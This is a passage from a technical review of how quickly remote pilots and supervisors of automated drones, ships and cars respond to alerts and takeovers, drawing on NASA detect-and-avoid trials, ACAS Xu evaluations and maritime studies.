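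Surprise may be a bigger problem. Diarra and colleagues note that it can be particularly disruptive after a long period of automated flight, when pilots are not mentally prepared. Hancock and colleagues expect unexpected events to become rarer and more unusual as automation improves, which would give supervisors less experience of them. A supervisor may also be thinking about a different aircraft when the alert arrives. The pilots in the stall experiment, by contrast, had practised the right response minutes earlier.

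In the crane example, an extra delay of 2.1 seconds would not have changed the outcome. The slowest of the eight successful responses would have taken 18.1 seconds instead of 16, still within the 20-second limit. A wrong interpretation would be more serious. If the supervisor mistook the alert for a camera fault and ordered the drone to continue, the drone would hit the crane no matter how quickly the order came.

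## Simulator trials of remote pilots responding to traffic alerts

Trials in which remote pilots steer a simulated aircraft away from other traffic come closest to testing how quickly a supervisor can respond. Researchers ran many of them to support RTCA's detect-and-avoid (DAA) standards, which make the remote pilot responsible for avoiding other aircraft. The pilots type in a heading or height and the autopilot flies the aircraft, so the task is more like supervision than steering a car or recovering from a stall would be.

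Smith, Rorie and colleagues describe a typical NASA set-up in *UAS Pilot Assessments of Display and Alerting*. Sixteen active-duty remote pilots each sat in a closed room and flew a simulated MQ-9, a large military drone, with a mouse and keyboard. In another room, a controller answered them on the radio and other people flew the surrounding traffic. After about 90 minutes of training, each pilot made four flights of about 45 minutes. Every flight contained six scripted conflicts that would have ended in a collision without action by the pilot. The pilots also answered chat messages and dealt with simulated faults when they had time.

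The response time in these trials runs from the alert until the pilot sends the first avoiding command to the aircraft. It includes any conversation with the controller but not the manoeuvre.

### The parts of a response

A safety study may need millions of simulated encounters, far too many for real pilots to fly. Guendel, Kuffner and Maki (2017), in *A Model of Unmanned Aircraft Pilot Detect and Avoid Maneuver Decisions*, therefore built a simulated pilot from experiments with real ones. In one experiment, 26 remote pilots each flew 23 encounters, and in another, 27 remote pilots each flew 18. In a third, 50 pilots of crewed aircraft each flew 50 encounters of about a minute, mainly to show how people correct a first manoeuvre. The simulated pilot draws each delay at random from a distribution.

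| Delay | Distribution | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alert and forming a plan | Exponential | 5 s |
| Getting the controller's approval | Gamma, shape 5.5 and scale 2 | 11 s |
| Entering and sending the command | Exponential | 3 s |
| Next manoeuvre, corrective or warning alert | 6 s plus exponential | 9 s |
| Next manoeuvre, preventive alert | 9 s plus exponential | 15 s |
| Next manoeuvre, no alert | 12 s plus exponential | 24 s |
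| Next manoeuvre, well clear lost or unavoidable | Exponential | 3 s |

The initial delay averaged 3.9 seconds in the experiment that supplied most of the other values. Guendel and colleagues raised it to 5 seconds for two reasons. The pilots' only task was to avoid traffic, which may have primed them to respond quickly. The pilots also asked for approval by clicking a button instead of speaking to a controller, so they may have learned to click first and decide while they waited for approval.

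Pilots took longer to start responding when the intruder was climbing or descending. In the first experiment, the delay averaged 8.6 seconds for these intruders and 4.4 seconds for level ones. In the second, the averages were 4.5 and 3.6 seconds. A map seen from above shows a turn clearly, but a human pilot has to work out mentally where a climbing aircraft will cross the drone's path, a difficulty the simulated pilot does not have.

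The radio exchange with the controller takes up more than half of the average response time to a corrective alert. Guendel and colleagues took this delay from recordings of live radio calls in an earlier NASA trial. It runs from the start of the pilot's request to the end of the controller's reply, so it excludes any wait for a busy frequency to clear. The simulated pilot skips or breaks off the exchange if the alert reaches the warning level.

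Adding the means gives 19 seconds for a corrective alert and 8 for a warning. The distributions also show how often a response takes much longer. For a warning, the chance that the pilot has still not sent a command after *t* seconds is

*P = 2.5 exp(−t/5) − 1.5 exp(−t/3)*

The table gives the results for both alerts, assuming that the delays vary independently and that the corrective alert does not turn into a warning.

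| Time since the alert | No command yet, corrective alert | No command yet, warning alert |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 92% | 28% |
| 20 s | 39% | 4% |
| 30 s | 8% | 0.6% |
| 40 s | 1% | 0.1% |

The time between a warning and the predicted loss of well clear depends on the system's settings. It was up to 25 seconds in Guendel and colleagues' first experiment and up to 35 seconds in the other two. In 1.6% of these simulated responses, the pilot has sent no command after 25 seconds, and in 0.2%, none after 35 seconds. More responses than that would come too late, because the aircraft also needs time to turn.

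The exponential distribution fits short delays only roughly. Its most likely value is zero, and under it 18% of initial delays are shorter than a second, which is hardly enough time to read an alert and form a plan.

Guendel and colleagues checked the simulated pilot by running each of the 18 encounters in the second experiment 1,000 times. Scaled to the size of the experiment, the simulated pilot lost well clear about 34 times, compared with 38 for the real pilots. The test was not fully independent, because most of the simulated pilot's delays came from the same experiment. The simulated pilot did better than the real ones in two encounters where the intruder turned towards the drone and the corrective alert soon became a warning. The real pilots were slower to start, and Guendel and colleagues suggest that some of them were still waiting for the controller or found the situation hard to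 interpret. A safety study that uses the simulated pilot may therefore be too optimistic about urgent encounters like these.

In an example with a million encounters, perfect sensors and the simulated pilot in charge, a near mid-air collision was 3.9% as likely as it would have been if nobody had acted. About 44% of the remaining near collisions would not have happened without the pilot's manoeuvre. So a timely response can still be wrong, usually because nobody knows what the intruder will do next.

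### Staying well clear with ACAS Xu

The 16 pilots tested ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft and part of the family meant to replace TCAS. It shows the pilot which headings and heights to avoid in order to stay well clear, and issues resolution advisories if the danger grows. Unlike TCAS, it can order turns as well as climbs and descents. It has no warning alert, so a corrective alert leads straight to a resolution advisory (Rorie, Smith and colleagues, 2020, *A human-in-the-loop evaluation of ACAS Xu*).

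The pilots took about 17 seconds on average to respond to corrective alerts (Monk, Keeler and colleagues, 2020, *ACAS-Xu Run 5 HITL (June 2019) SC-228 WG 1.3 Results Outbrief*). Pilots using different software in a 2016 NASA trial took almost exactly as long. Both times are close to the simulated pilot's 19 seconds.

For intruders that broadcast their position, 17 seconds was usually quick enough, and the aircraft lost well clear in only 5% of the conflicts that began with a corrective alert. Six of the nine losses came from a display fault that made unsafe climbs and descents look safe. The other three had human causes: one pilot returned to course too soon, one chose a poor manoeuvre and one had to wait for the controller on a congested frequency.

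Results were much worse when only the drone's radar could detect the intruder. The radar had a range of 6.7 nautical miles (12.4 kilometres), and the scripted intruder came head-on at 140 knots. The corrective alert lasted 16 seconds on average before it became a resolution advisory, slightly less than the pilots' usual response time. In 37 of 65 conflicts, the advisory came before the pilot had manoeuvred. In 16 more, the pilot manoeuvred but still received an advisory. Only 12 conflicts ended without an advisory, and the aircraft lost well clear in 35% of cases.

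The pilots appear to have responded faster to these intruders, in 12.8 seconds on average, but this average covers only the 28 conflicts in which they manoeuvred before the advisory. Pilots who would have needed 20 seconds were mostly left out, just as drivers who crash before responding are left out of the average takeover time.

### Resolution advisories with the command already entered

In the same trial, pilots responded to the first resolution advisory of an encounter in 2.9 seconds on average and to later ones in 2.7 seconds. Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024) report in *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* that individual times ranged from less than 1 second to more than 10 seconds.

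These times are so short because the software chose the manoeuvre and entered the new heading or height into the ground station, so the pilot only had to click "Send". NASA added this feature after a smaller test, which Rorie, Sadler and colleagues (2019) describe in *ACAS Xu Engineering Analysis Results*. That test had five participants in each of its two parts, with no other traffic and no secondary tasks. Even so, participants were often too slow when they had to enter the command themselves. They averaged 4.5 seconds for a climb or descent, 7.4 for a turn and 9.1 for both at once, according to Monk, Keeler and colleagues.

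The standards require a response within 5 seconds to a first advisory and within 2.5 seconds to a later one. When the command was already entered, pilots met the first limit 97% of the time and the second 70%. When it was not, the average response met the 5-second limit only for climbs and descents. The 2.9 seconds is therefore the time an alert person takes to notice an order and approve it, and is of little use for estimating how long a supervisor needs to understand a conflict and choose a way out.

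Pilots also had difficulty with repeated orders. A single turn advisory typically went through four or five target headings, changing as often as every 5 seconds. At that rate, if a pilot needs 2.7 seconds to respond to each heading, responding takes up more than half of the encounter. Pilots complied with the first target heading 88% to 98% of the time, but with later ones only 51% of the time. They complied with 94% of orders to climb or descend, which changed less often.

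Most of the pilots who ignored a new heading did so deliberately, because they were already turning the right way and considered the update unnecessary. The station also made no sound to announce the update. Low compliance in this trial is therefore weak evidence of inattention. But people are poorly suited to following a target that changes every few seconds, which matters if safety depends on the exact heading. When NASA's researchers later tried a revised version of ACAS Xu themselves, about 11 seconds passed before the first update.

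### Faster responses at shorter radar range

Small drones cannot carry a radar with a range of 12 kilometres. In *An Examination of Two Non-Cooperative Detect and Avoid Well Clear Definitions*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues gave 12 active-duty pilots a simulated radar that detected intruders at 3.5 nautical miles (6.5 kilometres). The pilots flew with two definitions of well clear: the 2,200-foot cylinder that RTCA's committee eventually chose, and a 2,000-foot zone with a 15-second time term. The second definition set off alerts longer before a potential collision, but left less time between the first alert and the loss of well clear.

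The pilots responded to corrective alerts in about 12.5 seconds, more than 5 seconds faster than in the earlier NASA research. They stayed well clear in 99% of 184 conflicts and failed to do so in two. The same pilot flew both, and tried to avoid the intruder by changing altitude alone.

The pilots responded faster partly because their decision was easier. The simulated drone climbed at only 500 feet per minute, too slowly to escape vertically, so they only had to choose which way to turn and how far. They also felt more urgency, because intruders set off an alert as soon as they appeared on the screen and the pilots could not tell how soon a corrective alert would become a warning. Drivers also responded sooner when they had less time, so some of the difference probably reflects motivation rather than ability.

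The pilots saved time partly by coordinating less with the controller. The table shows how often they told the controller their intentions, and how often they had approval, before manoeuvring in response to a corrective alert.

| Definition of well clear | Average length of corrective alert | Told the controller first | Had approval first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,200-foot cylinder | 23.0 s | 93% | 64% |
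| 2,000 feet and 15 seconds | 16.6 s | 76% | 51% |

In the earlier research, pilots had approval before 86% of their manoeuvres. Monk, Rorie and colleagues do not blame carelessness for the manoeuvres made without approval. When they could, the pilots called the controller about 7 or 8 seconds after the alert, but a warning often appeared before the controller answered, and they had been told to turn at once when that happened. A longer conversation would have left less time to avoid the intruder.

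An unapproved turn can still cause problems, because the controller may have been about to move the other aircraft or may have a third aircraft on the side to which the drone turns. The trial measured whether the drone stayed clear of the scripted intruder, so its 99% success rate does not account for problems caused by surprising the controller.

### Assumptions compared with measurements

The limits of 5 and 2.5 seconds for resolution advisories match a standard model that the International Civil Aviation Organization published for pilots on board the aircraft. Those pilots have their hands near the controls and normally don't need software to relay their commands. Guendel and colleagues cite work suggesting that even these pilots' responses to TCAS vary more widely than the 5-second assumption allows.

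Santiago's *Proposal for a Sample Pilot Response Model* suggests fixed delays, based on an earlier NASA trial, for the alerts that come before an advisory. A simulated pilot would wait 25 seconds after a corrective alert, 10 seconds after a warning and 5 seconds before any further manoeuvre.

| Alert | Assumed delay | Measured average |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | 25 s (Santiago), 19 s (Guendel and colleagues) | 17 s with ACAS Xu, 12.5 s with the 3.5-mile radar |
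| Warning | 10 s (Santiago), 8 s (Guendel and colleagues) | 8.5 s with the 3.5-mile radar |
| First resolution advisory | 5 s | 2.9 s with the command already entered, 4.3 to 9.1 s without |
| Later resolution advisory | 2.5 s | 2.7 s with the command already entered, 5.2 to 7.5 s without |

Santiago's constants are cautious estimates of the average response time, but they leave out the pilots who respond slowly. If a warning comes 25 seconds before the predicted loss of well clear and every simulated pilot acts 10 seconds later, each has 15 seconds left for the manoeuvre. With the distributions that Guendel and colleagues use, 4% of pilots take more than 20 seconds and have less than 5 left. A simulation with the fixed delay would miss these failures, even though its average delay is longer. Santiago mentioned a distribution fitted to the trial data as an alternative.

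The radio link and traffic display add further delay. According to Stroeve and colleagues, the 2021 edition of RTCA's standard, DO-365B, allows up to 1 second to send data down, 1 second to send a command up and half a second to update the display. If a pilot takes the full 5 seconds to answer an advisory, the command might not reach the aircraft until 7.5 seconds after the onboard system issued the advisory. In the head-on encounter with detection at 1 kilometre, the climb had to begin within 6.8 seconds, so a system can meet every limit in the standard and still respond too late.

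### How the simulated pilot changes the safety result

Stroeve and colleagues tested how much these assumptions matter. They simulated 72 encounters between two uncrewed aircraft at 8,000 feet, each with ACAS Xu and its own remote pilot. Without a response, all the encounters would have ended in a collision. The aircraft met at four different angles, flew at 120 or 140 knots, and were level, climbing or descending.

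The researchers then varied only how the pilots responded. In some runs, both pilots followed the guidance for staying well clear without calling a controller, and most of their commands took effect 4.5 seconds after the guidance changed. In others, they spent another 10 seconds coordinating with a controller, for a total of 14.5 seconds. The pilots could also use turns, height changes or both. The table shows how often the aircraft lost well clear when the pilots followed only this guidance and ignored resolution advisories.

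| Pilots' manoeuvres | Perfect sensors, 4.5 s | Perfect sensors, 14.5 s | Sensor errors, 4.5 s | Sensor errors, 14.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns and height changes | 2.8% | 9.7% | 0.8% | 4.2% |
| Height changes only | 12.5% | 23.6% | 4.6% | 13.5% |
| Turns only | 16.7% | 27.8% | 13.8% | 21.4% |

The failure rate for the same equipment in the same encounters can therefore range from less than 1% to more than 25%. With perfect sensors and the longer delay, each way of manoeuvring led to at least one near mid-air collision, but none occurred when the pilots also obeyed resolution advisories. Pilots who ignored the earlier guidance and waited for the advisories failed to stay well clear in at least 69% of encounters, however they manoeuvred.

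In one encounter, a faster response kept two aircraft from getting past each other. Both flew at 120 knots on courses 45 degrees apart, one climbing and the other descending. With the longer delay, they swerved a few times and then passed each other. With the shorter delay, each kept turning away and then back towards its route, where it met the other again. They were still doing this when the simulation ended, five minutes after they should have passed. Stroeve and colleagues call this a livelock. When they added sensor errors, the small differences broke the pattern in seven of ten runs.

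Real pilots would probably notice the livelock and end it. The simulated pilots return to their route as soon as the guidance allows, do not apply right-of-way rules and have no controller to separate them. The livelock is therefore more useful as a warning about software that follows the guidance automatically than as a prediction of human behaviour.

Each simulated pilot also had a fixed delay, so the percentages show the effect of a consistently slower pilot rather than one who is occasionally very slow. Stroeve argues in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* that tests of these systems have accounted for variation between pilots only to a limited extent.

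### Pilots who were waiting for a conflict

The pilots in the ACAS Xu trial met a scripted conflict every seven and a half minutes on average. They had trained for it that morning, had only one aircraft to watch and knew that the exercise was about avoiding traffic. In Guendel and colleagues' first experiment, pilots who were allowed to manoeuvre at any time often did so before any alert appeared. A disengaged supervisor would not be following the traffic closely enough to act that early.

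After the trial with the 3.5-mile radar, pilots insisted that their performance was "as good as it gets". They expected long shifts, link delays and a busier radio frequency to slow them down in real operations. Guendel and colleagues also point out that nobody was yet doing this job routinely, so habits may change once people do.

These results are therefore most useful as an upper limit on what to expect from a supervisor. If an intruder comes too quickly for a trained pilot who is waiting for it, a supervisor who is thinking about something else is unlikely to do better. The head-on intruder set off an advisory before the pilot's first manoeuvre in 37 of 65 conflicts, so people can't dependably avoid it, at least when the corrective alert is the only early notice. A pilot's success in the trials is much weaker evidence of how an unprepared supervisor would do.

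Some parts of the measured response time are more likely than others to apply outside the trials. A controller takes about as long to answer a disengaged supervisor as an alert one, though the 11 seconds do not apply where no controller is responsible for the airspace. The time needed to enter a command depends mostly on the station's design. Distraction mainly affects the initial delay, which the trials did not measure after hours without an alert. In the stall experiment, airline pilots took about two seconds longer to respond when the stall surprised them than when they expected it, but they had been flying and practising minutes before.

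If disengagement tripled the average initial delay, from 5 seconds to 15, and the delay still followed an exponential distribution, the average response to a warning would rise from 8 seconds to 18. That average is still soon enough if the warning comes 25 seconds before the predicted loss of well clear, but the share of supervisors who have sent no command by the time of the predicted loss would rise from 1.6% to about 24%. With a warning 35 seconds before, the share would rise from 0.2% to about 12%. The threefold increase is an assumption, and a supervisor who has left the desk would take longer.

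## Regaining awareness at a distance, and whether driving results apply

The time a disengaged supervisor needs to notice a problem and form a plan depends partly on how much information about the flight reaches the ground. A pilot on board feels the aircraft speed up, tilt and shake, hears the engine, and sees movement at the edge of vision, without having to look for these cues. A remote supervisor gets only what sensors measure, the link transmits, and a screen or loudspeaker reproduces.

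### What the supervisor cannot feel or hear

Each of these cues gives early notice of different failures.

| Cue on board | Failures it can reveal early | Usual substitute on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Engine or rotor sound | A motor losing speed, an engine running roughly | A speed or power reading |
| Vibration | A chipped propeller, a worn bearing | A vibration reading, if the aircraft has a sensor for it |
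| Acceleration | A sudden loss of thrust, a lurch to one side | Changing figures for height, speed and tilt |
| Wide peripheral vision | An unintended roll or drift, smoke, nearby aircraft | A map and a camera with a narrower view |

If a hovering aircraft lost a tenth of the thrust it needs, someone on board would feel the drop almost at once. After one second the aircraft would have sunk only half a metre, so a height display in whole metres may not have changed. From 30 metres it would reach the ground in 7.8 seconds, so noticing the drop one second later uses up about an eighth of the time available.

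Many failures produce no sensation that a pilot on board would notice. A drifting position estimate, a falling battery charge and a very gentle turn can all feel normal, so the pilot has to read them from instruments, as a remote supervisor does. The supervisor's lack of physical cues therefore matters most in sudden mechanical failures. In hover, many of those are over before a remote command could help, so restoring the cues would be most useful for faults that develop more slowly, such as a rough engine in cruise or a propeller that shakes for a while before it breaks.

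People who supervise ships remotely face the same problem. In *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, six people supervised simulated uncrewed cargo vessels from shore, using a prototype built on a full ship's bridge system. Limits on what they could perceive were among the main difficulties, even though the researchers assumed each piece of equipment was reliable.

### Experiments with live sound

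In *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience*, Williams (2012) tested for the FAA how pilots at a simulated control station reacted to system failures with and without sound. Sound improved their responses to engine failures but not to heading control failures. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the sound condition included an audible warning for both failures, but only the engine failure also came with engine noise. Williams could not tell whether the noise explained the difference in results. This is plausible because a change in engine noise identifies the fault, whereas a warning tone only prompts the pilot to look for one. But a heading failure may also be harder to confirm, since the pilot has to watch the aircraft for a while to see that it isn't turning as commanded.

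Williams had also expected pilots to become less vigilant at higher levels of automation, but they did not. Williams suggests this may be because the flights lasted only about 40 minutes and the task was simple. The result is weak evidence of how vigilant pilots would be in the sixth hour of a quiet shift.

*Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, a 2019 thesis from the University of New South Wales, notes that researchers have linked the lack of sensory cues to higher accident rates than those of crewed aircraft. Missing cues may explain only part of the difference, because uncrewed aircraft are often cheaper and have fewer backup systems. The thesis covers three experiments with live sound from the aircraft. In the first, pilots flew a small multirotor by hand under two viewing conditions. The second used automated flight and added non-pilots, and the third also varied the volume around a comfortable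 level.

Live sound does not always help. In a related experiment, 36 people monitored an automated flight beyond visual line of sight. Sound improved their decisions at low and moderate workload but not at high workload, which a supervisor is likely to face in an emergency. A supervisor of ten aircraft also could not follow all the engines at once, so software would have to choose which one the supervisor hears, and to do that it would need to have already detected the fault.

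### Returning to a flight after an interruption

A supervisor can lose track of a flight by attending to something else for even a minute. Chancey and Politowicz (2024), in *Interruptions in Multi-Vehicle Supervision (DRACO)*, give two explanations: memory of the original task fades while attention is elsewhere, and people often don't notice that a display has changed unless they saw it change. DRACO (Distracted Remote-operators in Autonomous Concepts of Operation) is a NASA experiment designed to measure both effects in people who supervise several aircraft.

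Chancey and Politowicz planned to have 30 people with drone-operating or piloting experience watch ten-minute recordings of two or four highly automated eVTOLs. From time to time, participants would have to switch to a memory task, judging whether each mark appeared in the same place as the one three steps earlier. The task uses the same kind of spatial memory as tracking aircraft, and stands in for work such as troubleshooting one vehicle or answering a message. The researchers would vary the length and frequency of these interruptions and include runs with none. Three times per recording, they would pause to ask participants for each aircraft's position, height, speed, heading and next sector, then compare the answers with the correct values.

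They expected longer interruptions to make participants' answers less accurate, more frequent interruptions to reduce situation awareness at all three levels, and four aircraft to be harder to follow than two. A good understanding of the whole operation might offset some of the loss, because an expert can infer what an aircraft probably did during the interruption. They also noted that a supervisor who is never interrupted may get bored and stop paying attention. Eight of the 30 participants had taken part by October 2024. Even with complete data, the experiment measures what people know, not how fast they would act, because they watch a recording and cannot send commands.

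The earlier experiments that Chancey and Politowicz review do not all agree. Perry and Scerbo found that students detected more changes when nobody interrupted them. In an experiment by Cummings, the experts who paid most attention to a chat window performed worse, but they answered questions about the situation roughly as accurately as the others. Gartenberg and colleagues had students watch one, two or three videos of vehicles and interrupted half of them. The interrupted students were not significantly worse at reporting what was there, but they understood it less well. A supervisor may therefore come back to the screen, read every number correctly and still misjudge what is wrong.

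Aerospace America describes other multi-vehicle tests at NASA's Langley centre. The researchers concluded that critical information should be easy to reach when something urgent happens. A consultant who attended their presentation understood them to say that more than four aircraft per person would be a problem. Politowicz cautioned that the results might not apply to every kind of operation.

Someone who takes over an aircraft from a colleague starts with even less knowledge of the flight. NASA put this problem to 13 pilots, controllers and a dispatcher over eight days of online discussion in May 2022. As Wolter and Davikoff report, the group drew up a list of what the newcomer needs:

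- the aircraft's position, height and speed
- the clearances it has received and those it expects
- anything abnormal about the flight
- nearby traffic and, if it matters, the cargo

Software could fill in such a checklist, but the pilots wanted the newcomer to verify every item. They also suggested keeping running notes on each flight, and seating together pilots who cover the same region so the newcomer already knows the weather and traffic. In a planned handoff, the newcomer could watch over a colleague's shoulder before taking control.

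An unplanned handoff leaves no time for that. The pilots generally preferred to keep the aircraft in trouble and hand over the healthy ones, because explaining an abnormal flight takes longer. They made an exception for busy airspace. If the healthy aircraft is on approach to a major airport and the troubled one is in cruise, it may be safer to hand over the troubled one. The group did not much like having standby pilots, who would cost too much, and could not agree on when legal responsibility passes to the pilot taking over.

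These are expert opinions about an operation that does not yet exist, and nobody timed a handoff. But the list also applies to the original supervisor. If that person has been busy with another aircraft for ten minutes, their knowledge of most items on it will be out of date. Suppose the checklist has seven essential items and each takes 2 seconds to read. Reading them all would take 14 seconds, almost three times what the crane example allowed for understanding. The supervisor could skip most of these items to press "hold", but would need them to choose a landing site.

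### Takeovers of ships from shore

Shipping companies are also moving operators from the vessel to a desk. First results by Shyshova and colleagues (2024) on highly automated inland vessels suggest that takeovers will last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios (cited in Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025, *Foundation models on the bridge*). That is several times the average in the driving experiments, although the operator of a river barge generally has more time than a driver does.

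Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested 32 people, some trained navigators and some gamers. Each participant monitored one or three simulated vessels for 5 or 30 minutes, then had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event. In the first event, the automation detected the problem and handed over control, while in the second the participant had to detect it. Only some participants had decision-support software.

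People performed worse with three vessels than with one, worse with 20 seconds than with 60, and worse without the software. Professional navigators did no better overall than gamers. The longer wait affected how bored people felt but had only a minor effect on performance. But half an hour is short compared with a working shift, and everyone knew something was going to happen.

Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?*, interrupted helmsmen on simulated Baltic routes to question them about the situation. The helmsmen knew less when the autopilot was steering and when their workload was high, and the two effects were additive. A supervisor of several automated aircraft has to deal with both automation and high workload.

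*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, by Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, examines much longer takeovers through a survey of 47 ship's masters. A master who rests in a cabin while a junior officer runs the ship is, in a sense, supervising an autonomous vessel. The masters estimated that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to decide, and some said 10 minutes. More experienced masters did not give shorter estimates. In the calls they remembered as most stressful, they had 8.1 minutes before it would have been too late and used 3.1. Those figures come from memory, and the masters had to get to the bridge first, but they show that a slow takeover can work when the emergency leaves enough time.

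The masters also rated their sources of information. Of the 37 who answered about their most stressful call, 27 rated the junior officer's handover as effective and only one as ineffective. Eighteen rated the bridge's automated messages and alarms as effective and 11 as ineffective. A colleague can pass on details that an alarm is unlikely to include, such as that the other ship has ignored two radio calls, but a supervisor who takes over from software has no colleague to ask.

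Research on remotely supervised cars supports the same conclusion. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) cite Meir and colleagues for the finding that long routine monitoring makes remote operators disengage. They also cite Mutzenich and colleagues (2021) for the view that building awareness in a control centre is fundamentally different from building it inside the vehicle.

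### Cars and drones monitored from the same desk

Wang and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments that tested the same people with both ground and air vehicles. Eighteen students and researchers used three large monitors to watch an automated car or drone through four cameras. After about ten seconds, up to three other vehicles closed in on it at 15 metres per second. Participants pressed a key when they were ready, with no time limit, and reported how many vehicles were approaching, from where and in what order. They then rated their own awareness and workload.

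In some trials, participants also wore a vest that vibrated on the side the hazard came from, and in others they had only the vest, with the screens off. With only the screens, the average awareness score was 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone. Wang and colleagues calculate this score by adding ratings of understanding and available attention, then subtracting a rating of the situation's demands. Compared with the car, higher demand lowered the drone's score by 5.6 points and poorer understanding lowered it by 2.1, while greater attention from participants raised it by 2.4.

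So most of the gap reflects how hard the drone task felt. The task was also harder by design, because hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights instead of 8 positions on one level. Real airspace also has a third dimension, so this difference does not make the comparison unfair, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of height from the effect of having more positions to watch.

The vest results warrant more caution. Participants rated their awareness higher with the vest alone than with the screens alone, in both vehicles, with no increase in workload. They may well have known more about where the hazards were, but they may also have felt more confident because there was less to look at. The published analysis covers the ratings but not the accuracy or speed of the reports, and Wang and colleagues cite a comparison in which this kind of rating was more closely related to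 people's confidence than to their knowledge. From a vibration on the left shoulder alone, a supervisor can tell where something is, but not whether it is an aircraft or a crane.

### Which driving results carry over

The times from these settings differ enormously, partly because researchers stopped the clock at different points.

| Person | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Driver in an automated car | Request to first deliberate control input | 2.7 s on average |
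| Remote pilot with the 3.5-mile radar | Warning alert to first command | 8.5 s on average |
| Operator of an automated inland vessel | Takeover in a simplified scenario | over 20 s |
| Ship's master in an emergency | Call to being ready to decide, on the bridge | 2.9 min on average |

A driver's response time ends when the driver touches the brake, perhaps before working out what is ahead, whereas a remote pilot's cannot end until the pilot has chosen a heading or height. Even if both were measured the same way, there are good reasons to expect a driver to be faster.

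A driver can see in one look through the windscreen where a hazard is, how far away it is and roughly how fast it is approaching. A remote supervisor has to work this out from a map, some figures and an alert, and cannot feel the aircraft react.

A driver also has only one car, so there is no doubt about which vehicle needs help and no queue of others waiting. A supervisor with several aircraft has to finish or drop one task, find the right aircraft and remember what it was doing. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that any estimate of how many aircraft one person can manage must include the time aircraft spend waiting for that person. They count mental reorientation as part of this waiting time, along with queues and the extra wait when the operator has not noticed that an aircraft needs help.

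A driver can also brake, and a car at 120 kilometres per hour that slows by 7 metres per second every second stops in about 5 seconds and 80 metres. It is then usually safer than it was, and the driver has time to think. A multirotor with working motors can do much the same by hovering, as the drone in the crane example does, at least until its battery runs low. An aeroplane has to keep flying. At 50 metres per second and a bank of 20 degrees, it takes 88 seconds to fly a full circle, which is 1.4 kilometres across, and if its engine has failed, it loses height throughout. Ships are closer to cars in this respect. Christensen and colleagues propose software that holds a vessel in place or picks one cautious manoeuvre until the operator takes over. A ship can also keep a person on board as a precaution, which an uncrewed aircraft cannot do. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, concluded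 that a remotely steered inland vessel still needs a competent operator in the wheelhouse unless it has a reliable way to stay safe when the connection fails.

However, supervisors have some advantages over drivers. Employers can select and train supervisors, limit their hours and ban phone games, which many of the drivers were playing.

Training is unlikely to close the gap, though. The remote pilots in the NASA trials were trained and on duty, and their average response time to a warning was still three times the drivers'.

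A supervisor can also send one high-level command and let the autopilot fly, so the drivers' slow return to steady steering should not apply. Their erratic attention after a handover is more relevant. A supervisor may press "hold" within seconds but need much longer to decide what the aircraft should do next.

Most effects found in driving plausibly run in the same direction for remote supervisors. Drivers responded later when another task occupied their eyes and sooner when they had practised. Operators of ships and drones likewise do worse when they have more vehicles, more work or less software support. The effect of holding a device probably doesn't apply, because a supervisor's hand may already be on the mouse.

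Supervisors' response times should also vary widely, as drivers' do. The masters averaged 2.9 minutes, but the slowest answers took more than three times as long. Remote pilots' responses to resolution advisories also varied widely. A supervisor's times may vary even more than a driver's because they also depend on what the other aircraft need at that moment.

The specific response times measured in drivers do not apply to remote supervisors. In the head-on encounter with detection at 1 kilometre, a drone that climbs at 1,000 feet per minute must start climbing within 4.8 seconds. If the link takes 1 second each way, a supervisor who responds as fast as the average driver would deliver the command after 4.7 seconds, just in time. At the remote pilots' average of 8.5 seconds, the command would arrive after 10.5 seconds, when the two aircraft are about 110 metres apart and little more than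 a second from colliding.

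## Experiments with alerts and displays meant to speed the response

A designer can help supervisors respond in time by raising the alert earlier or by helping them notice the alert, understand it, choose a response or enter the command more quickly. Researchers have tested aids for each of these steps, often with only ten or twenty participants.

### Earlier warnings

Santiago and Mueller (2015), in *Pilot Evaluation of a UAS Detect-and-Avoid System’s Effectiveness in Remaining Well Clear*, tested eight traffic displays with 21 professional remote pilots in two experiments. Pilots were much more likely to stay well clear when they had more warning. In the first experiment, 18 conflicts began with an alert 15 seconds or less before the predicted loss of well clear, and pilots lost well clear in 16 of them. In the second, they stayed well clear in 93% to 96% of conflicts when they had more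 than 20 seconds of warning, depending on the type of intruder, but in 50% to 76% when they had less.

Response times explain most of this. In the first experiment, the median response took 16 seconds without a controller's approval and 27 seconds with it. A 20-second warning therefore left the typical pilot 4 seconds to manoeuvre, even without calling the controller. Santiago and Mueller suggest a warning of at least 40 seconds.

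Pilots used some of the extra time to coordinate. When the intruder broadcast its position, pilots who got approval before acting were alerted an average of 102 seconds before closest approach, and those who acted without approval were alerted 91 seconds before. Both groups sent their command about 77 seconds before closest approach. The longer warning gave the controller a chance to object but didn't make the manoeuvre any earlier.

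Traffic alerts project flight paths forward, but to warn of a mechanical failure, software has to detect a sign that comes before it. A drone that loses all thrust at 30 metres hits the ground in 2.5 seconds, too soon for any supervisor to step in. If a cracked propeller vibrates for a minute before it breaks, and the software detects the vibration, the supervisor has a minute to order a landing, which is more time than any improvement to the screen could save.

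### Why a good predictor can be mostly wrong

Suppose a motor fails on one flight in 10,000. A predictor detects 99% of these failures in advance, but also raises a false alarm on 1% of flights without a failure. In a million flights, there are 100 failures and the predictor catches 99. It also raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. In general,

*share of alarms that are real = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))*

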